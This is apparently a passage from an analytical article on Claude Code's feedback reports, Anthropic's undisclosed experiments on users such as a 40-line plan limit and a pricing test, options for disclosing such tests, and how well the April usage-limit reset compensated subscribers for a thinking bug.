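Users can send reports to Anthropic with Claude Code's /feedback command. A report lets Anthropic see the conversation, which normally contains source code and command output, so engineers working on confidential projects may be unable to send one. They can still write a small example that contains none of their employer's code.

A complaint that Claude has become forgetful gives an engineer almost nothing to check unless it comes with the conversation, which shows the requests, the replies and the settings in use. With that information, Cherny could rule out the effort default as the cause in the five sessions he received.

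A reproducible example is more useful because it isolates a condition. Suppose a user suspects that breaks cause forgetfulness and runs the same short task six times, three with a 90-minute pause and three without. Claude forgets its earlier decision in all three paused runs and in none of the others. If the pause made no difference, the three failures would land on exactly the three paused runs only one time in 20. Six runs are too few to prove the cause, but they give Anthropic a place to start, and an engineer can repeat them on an older version to find when the fault began.

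A user's report can lead to a code fix and an automated test, or to one of the behavioral evals that the team builds from ranked user complaints. But Anthropic told nobody when it fixed the thinking bug, so users who had reported forgetfulness didn't know to check whether the problem was gone. A reply to each matching report would have given them a reason to report other problems.

### Undisclosed experiments

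Anthropic also tests changes on customers without telling them. In one case, a user noticed that plans had become terse in plan mode, where Claude writes a plan before it edits anything. According to Claude's output, its instructions limited plans to 40 lines. An Anthropic engineer then explained that the company was testing whether shorter plans would help people avoid usage limits without worsening the results. A few thousand users had received the strictest version. Early results showed little effect on limits, and the engineer ended the test.

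Users who object to such tests have a practical reason. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains told LeadDev that developers who don't know about a change have to guess whether the fault lies in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools. An undisclosed test can also distort a company's own measurements. If a firm compared programmers with and without Claude Code for two months, and Anthropic shortened the plans for half of the first group, the firm would attribute the effect to Claude Code in general. Defenders of silent tests reply that language models vary from run to run anyway, but repeating a task averages out only random variation, not a change that applies to the same account every time.

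The best argument for silence is that notice can bias the result. If only the people with shorter plans get a notice, some will complain because they expect the plans to be worse. Telling both groups that a test is running, without revealing who has which version, largely avoids this. In the earlier example, a change raises complaints from 1% to 1.2% of sessions. If the notice adds 0.3 percentage points in both groups, the rates become 1.3% and 1.5%, and the difference is still 0.2 points. By the same formula, Anthropic would need about 54,000 sessions per group instead of 43,000, which is a small increase for a product this popular.

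Such a general notice doesn't tell a programmer whether the test caused today's failure, however. Several compromises would give them more.

| Measure | What users gain | Drawback | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible experiment code | They can compare codes with colleagues and include them in reports | Users may work out what each code means | None announced |
| Opt-out | A stable product for important work | Results no longer cover the people who leave | For some settings, not for experiments in general |
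| Pinned version | The software on their computer stays the same | They miss fixes, and server settings can still change | Yes |
| Disclosure afterwards | They can reinterpret old results | It comes too late for debugging | In at least two cases, after users noticed |

An experiment code is the most promising of these. It could be a meaningless string, so users would know they were in a test but not what it changed. Two colleagues who got different results would see at once that their codes differed. If people compared codes and results online, they would eventually work out the groups, but many tests would be over by then.

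Anthropic can let users opt out of a test and still make a fair comparison if it randomly assigns the remaining users to groups. The results may not apply to the people who opted out, who are probably the heaviest users. Anthropic could keep them out of experiments and then closely monitor how the change affects them during the wider release.

Customers can already pin their version of Claude Code. Anthropic's release notes mention minimum and maximum versions, and customers can also choose the slower "stable" channel. But a team that had stayed on a version from the first week of April would still have had the thinking bug, although it would have avoided the word limits.

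Disclosure can also be too broad. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) covers a pricing test from the day before the postmortem. Anthropic had changed its public pricing page and documentation, although the test applied to only 2% of new sign-ups. It restored both pages after protests, and Willison asked whether the test was still running without public notice. Restoring the pages gave most readers accurate prices again, but people in the test still needed to see their own terms before they paid.

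### The reset of usage limits

On 23 April Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which The Decoder described as compensation. The reset was quick, and nobody had to file a claim or prove that a regression had affected them. It also addressed one of the harms, since the thinking bug had probably used up allowances too fast.

But the amount a subscriber got back from the reset had little to do with the amount they had lost to the bug. Suppose the bug made every task use 50% more tokens, so a weekly allowance for 100 tasks covered only 67. Over 15 days, a subscriber who always reached the limit would lose about 71 tasks. If that person had used 90% of the week's allowance by the reset on 23 April, they got 90 tasks back. If their new week had begun that morning, they got back almost none. And if they got 90 tasks back a day before the normal renewal, they couldn't use them all unless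 Anthropic also restarted the week.

Subscribers who never reached their limits gained nothing, though they may have lost hours to poor answers. People who had cancelled in frustration also gained nothing. Customers using Claude Code with an API key had the clearest financial loss because they paid directly for the additional tokens. Anthropic announced no credit for these customers.

Anthropic could probably have compensated users more accurately for the thinking bug. Each affected request carried the header that told the API to clear old thinking, so if Anthropic still had records of those requests, it could have estimated the wasted tokens for each account and returned them as allowance or credit. It would have been much harder to estimate the harm from the worse code that people got at medium effort or under the word limits.
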